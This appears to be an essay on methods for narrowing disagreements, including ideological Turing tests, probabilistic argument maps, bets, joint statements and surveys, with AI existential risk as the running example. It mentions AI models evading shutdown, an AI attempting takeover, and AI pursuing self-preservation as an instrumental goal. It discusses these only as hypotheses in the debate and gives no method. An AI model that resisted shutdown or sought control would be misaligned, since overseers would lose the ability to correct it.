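Alan Turing suggested judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. In *The Ideological Turing Test* (2011), the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan adapted the idea to politics. He proposed that libertarians question a group of people for an hour and then vote on who isn't really a libertarian. He offered to bet that he could pass for a liberal better than the liberal economist Paul Krugman could pass for a libertarian.

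*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) describes a version of the test run in Britain, in which 600 people wrote three reasons for their own side of a dispute about Brexit, veganism or Covid-19 vaccines, and three for the other side. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. A reason written for the other side passed if people on that side rated it at least as high, on average, as the average for their own side's reasons. About 54% passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. These rates are quite high, since many of a side's own reasons would also have fallen below that average.

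The researchers removed insults before raters saw the answers, which made passing easier. One writer had described opponents of vaccination as idiots who expect to become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." People who said they often read about the subject, or discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass by this measure. Passing was only weakly related to respect. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed.

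Other results are mixed. Econlib describes a 1972 study in which supporters and opponents of the Vietnam War both argued the other side's views less convincingly than their own. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, with 1,648 participants, reached the more positive conclusion stated in its title. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, an experiment with 203 people, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) found that arguing the opposite side reduced hostility and shifted people's own positions. The shift is a reason for some caution, since people may move towards whatever case they have just argued, whether it is good or bad.

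In a dispute about standards of evidence, the judges should ask what would change the other side's mind as well as what it believes. A sceptic posing as someone worried about AI might list every argument for alarm and still be caught when a judge asks what would reassure her. If she answers "ten years without a disaster", most worried people would know that she isn't one of them, because they expect quiet years even if the danger is real. But passing the test shows only that someone understands the other side. In the 2023 study, each group could state the other's main arguments, and the gap between them hardly changed.

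### Argument maps with probabilities

People who worry about AI don't all make the same argument, and Barnett and colleagues complain that there is no single text for a critic to answer. One remedy is an argument map. Its makers collect the claims that people's conclusions depend on, draw arrows from each claim to the claims it supports, and let each user enter probabilities. The software calculates what those probabilities imply.

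The most ambitious example is Modelling Transformative AI Risks, a project whose report came out in 2022. It drew on the literature and conversations with experts, and built on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements. Its map covers questions such as how people might build human-level AI, how fast it would improve after that, and whether it would have the aims its makers intended.

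An invented map with only three claims shows how this can help:

| Claim | Sceptic | Worried person | Sceptic's total if she borrows this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to take over by 2100 | 50% | 90% | 0.45% |
| It tries to, if it is able | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| People fail to stop it, if it tries | 10% | 50% | 1.25% |

The sceptic's total is 0.25% and the worried person's is 22.5%. If the sceptic accepted the worried person's estimate of whether AI would try to take over, her total would rise tenfold, so they should discuss that question first. Accepting the other estimate, of how soon AI will be able to take over, would less than double it.

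Someone who distrusts long arguments may object to the map itself. She can account for her distrust by giving the map a weight. Suppose she trusts it 10%, and otherwise relies on the historical record, which she thinks implies a risk of 0.01%. Even if she accepted all the worried person's numbers, her estimate would rise only to about 2.3%. If she trusted the map 50%, her estimate would be about 11%. Most of the remaining disagreement is then about that weight, which she can't work out from the map.

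The project's report explains the model and how people could use it. It doesn't test whether people who use the map come to agree, and there seems to be no good evidence either way.

### Bets

Two people can bet on any question that will have a clear answer if they give it different probabilities. On the METR question from the 2023 study, about whether AI models can evade shutdown, the median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 25%. Suppose the sceptic agrees to pay $90 if the answer is yes, and the concerned participant agrees to pay $10 if it is no. The sceptic expects to gain $9 on average, and the concerned participant $15. To bet, they have to agree on exact terms, which may expose a misunderstanding, and each has a reason not to exaggerate.

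In 1980 Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass starvation, and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years, after allowing for inflation. All five became cheaper, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, but he didn't change his mind about population. Economists later calculated that Ehrlich would have won over most ten-year periods in the twentieth century, so the result was partly luck. A single bet provides little evidence about a large theory, and people can usually find a reason to ignore the result.

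Bets on extinction work badly because nobody would be left to collect. Caplan and Yudkowsky tried to get around this in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky can therefore spend the money before any extinction happens.

Caplan's doomsday bet with Yudkowsky is effectively a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and its terms reveal little about either man's beliefs. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 elsewhere at 2% above inflation, he would have owed about $129 after 13 years instead of $200, both adjusted for inflation. Neither a bank nor Caplan could collect after doomsday, so the cheaper loan would have been better for Yudkowsky however likely he thought doom was. Doomsday also couldn't hurt either man's reputation, because no one would be left to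 judge them. The two sides would learn more by betting on events that should happen before doomsday if the worried side is right, though they first have to agree on what those events are.

### Joint statements by opponents

In November 2025 the *AI 2027* group published an essay with Narayanan and Kapoor on the views they shared. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The *AI 2027* group expected a radical transformation within about a decade.

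"Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" narrows a disagreement by listing what both sides accept. They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until someone develops a strong form of artificial general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, so AI systems shouldn't control critical systems. Both sides support transparency, auditing and reporting, and want governments to watch for companies secretly using AI to speed up AI research. They still disagree about whether strong systems will come soon and how suddenly the world will change.

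This is close to what double crux aims for, because both sides accept the same if-then statement and disagree about whether the "if" part is true. The policies they both support are mostly ways of collecting information, which need less evidence to justify than restrictions do. However, the essay describes agreement without measuring whether writing it changed anyone's views. Both sides also set out to find common ground, so their differences may look smaller than they are.

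### Surveys and transcripts

Researchers can also look for the source of a dispute without bringing the two sides together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people who work on AI and got 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought that people generally overstate those risks.

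Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea, used in Carlsmith's argument, that AI systems would pursue some of the same things, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to say that people overstate the risks. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

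The causation could run the other way, because people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. The correlation is also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Some of it may come from the small group of safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are worried. Field recruited most of them through one fellowship programme. And 51% of all respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, so many had evidently met the idea without learning its name.

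Field also had people read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. None of these texts changed views significantly. This is weak evidence against his explanation, because people had only a few minutes to read. The 2023 study is stronger evidence, because its sceptics spent weeks on the subject and hardly changed their estimates. Worried respondents in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with technical machine learning, so if unfamiliarity explained scepticism, a sceptic could argue that it explained concern too.

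The analysis of podcast interviews by Koçak and colleagues gives a more detailed picture of where arguments part. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and found that the conclusions conflicted in 82% of them. They then looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two people settled all the others. If people disagreed equally often about everything they mentioned, the two columns below would match:

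| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. But the categories can hide a dispute about standards. For example, the language models classified LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement about whether countermeasures will keep pace with AI as factual. Yet both men could accept the whole history of countermeasures and still disagree about whether it is a suitable reference class for a danger that allows no second chance.

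*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how people responded to the case for alarm. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes in March 2026. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event, estimating the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

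The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers moved the most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers had reason to move more, since more of what they heard was new to them. But an hour with a persuasive sceptic might have moved them just as far the other way, and the study had no such comparison. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

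The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise, comparing the observed split (29 people moved up and 6 moved down) with the assumption that either direction was equally likely. This is strong evidence that the event changed what people reported, but it is no evidence that their new estimates were more accurate. Newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, which seems a lot for one evening.

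Before the event, people who knew more about the arguments did not give significantly different estimates from people who knew less. This differs from Field's result, perhaps because a self-selected audience includes few people who know little and care little.

### AI as an aid

Language models can do some of the work in these methods. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes their use in a dispute between two camps of researchers. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the camps disagreed about whether they overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. The models organised the competing claims, helped identify the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers improved the drafts and ran two experiments, which showed that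 people do overestimate more for minorities in their own community. The two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses then converged. Mellers and colleagues did not compare this with a collaboration without AI, and they used the models only in a dispute that an experiment could settle.

Asking a model for the cruxes may not work. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which questions their own forecasts would depend on, then generated many forecasts and compared them to see where they differed. On whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model named the company's cash as a key question. But if the cash is assessed the same way in every forecast, it can't explain why the forecasts differ. They might instead differ over how much a rival's recent bankruptcy matters. Across 15 events and 59 basketball games, the predicted and actual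 cruxes overlapped less than they would have if the two lists had been pooled and split at random.

This test is demanding, because two lists pass only if they look like samples from the same pool. Still, a user would probably do better by having a model argue a question many times and comparing the arguments than by asking it once what matters. People may also misjudge what matters, since several concerned participants in 2023 changed their estimates because of political developments they had expected to matter little.

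By 2026, AI forecasters nearly matched professionals on short-term questions. They could cheaply estimate the chances of hundreds of possible cruxes, and how much each would change the forecasts for other near-term events. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-augmented predictions* that AI can also help people forecast. But success on questions that resolve within months is little evidence that a forecaster, whether human or AI, can predict extinction.

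In a dispute over standards, a model could point out that one person means "evidence" in the narrow sense and the other in the broad sense. It could apply someone's rule to fifty other cases and show her the verdicts she would reject. It might also collect the records that Ruth and Sam need to find out how well staged tests predict ordinary behaviour. It couldn't discover how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger, or who should lose when the evidence doesn't settle the question, because those aren't facts about the world. Ruth might suspect the model of playing down the danger from AI, and Sam might suspect it of repeating alarm from the texts it learned from. Both could still use it to find questions and then check the answers themselves.
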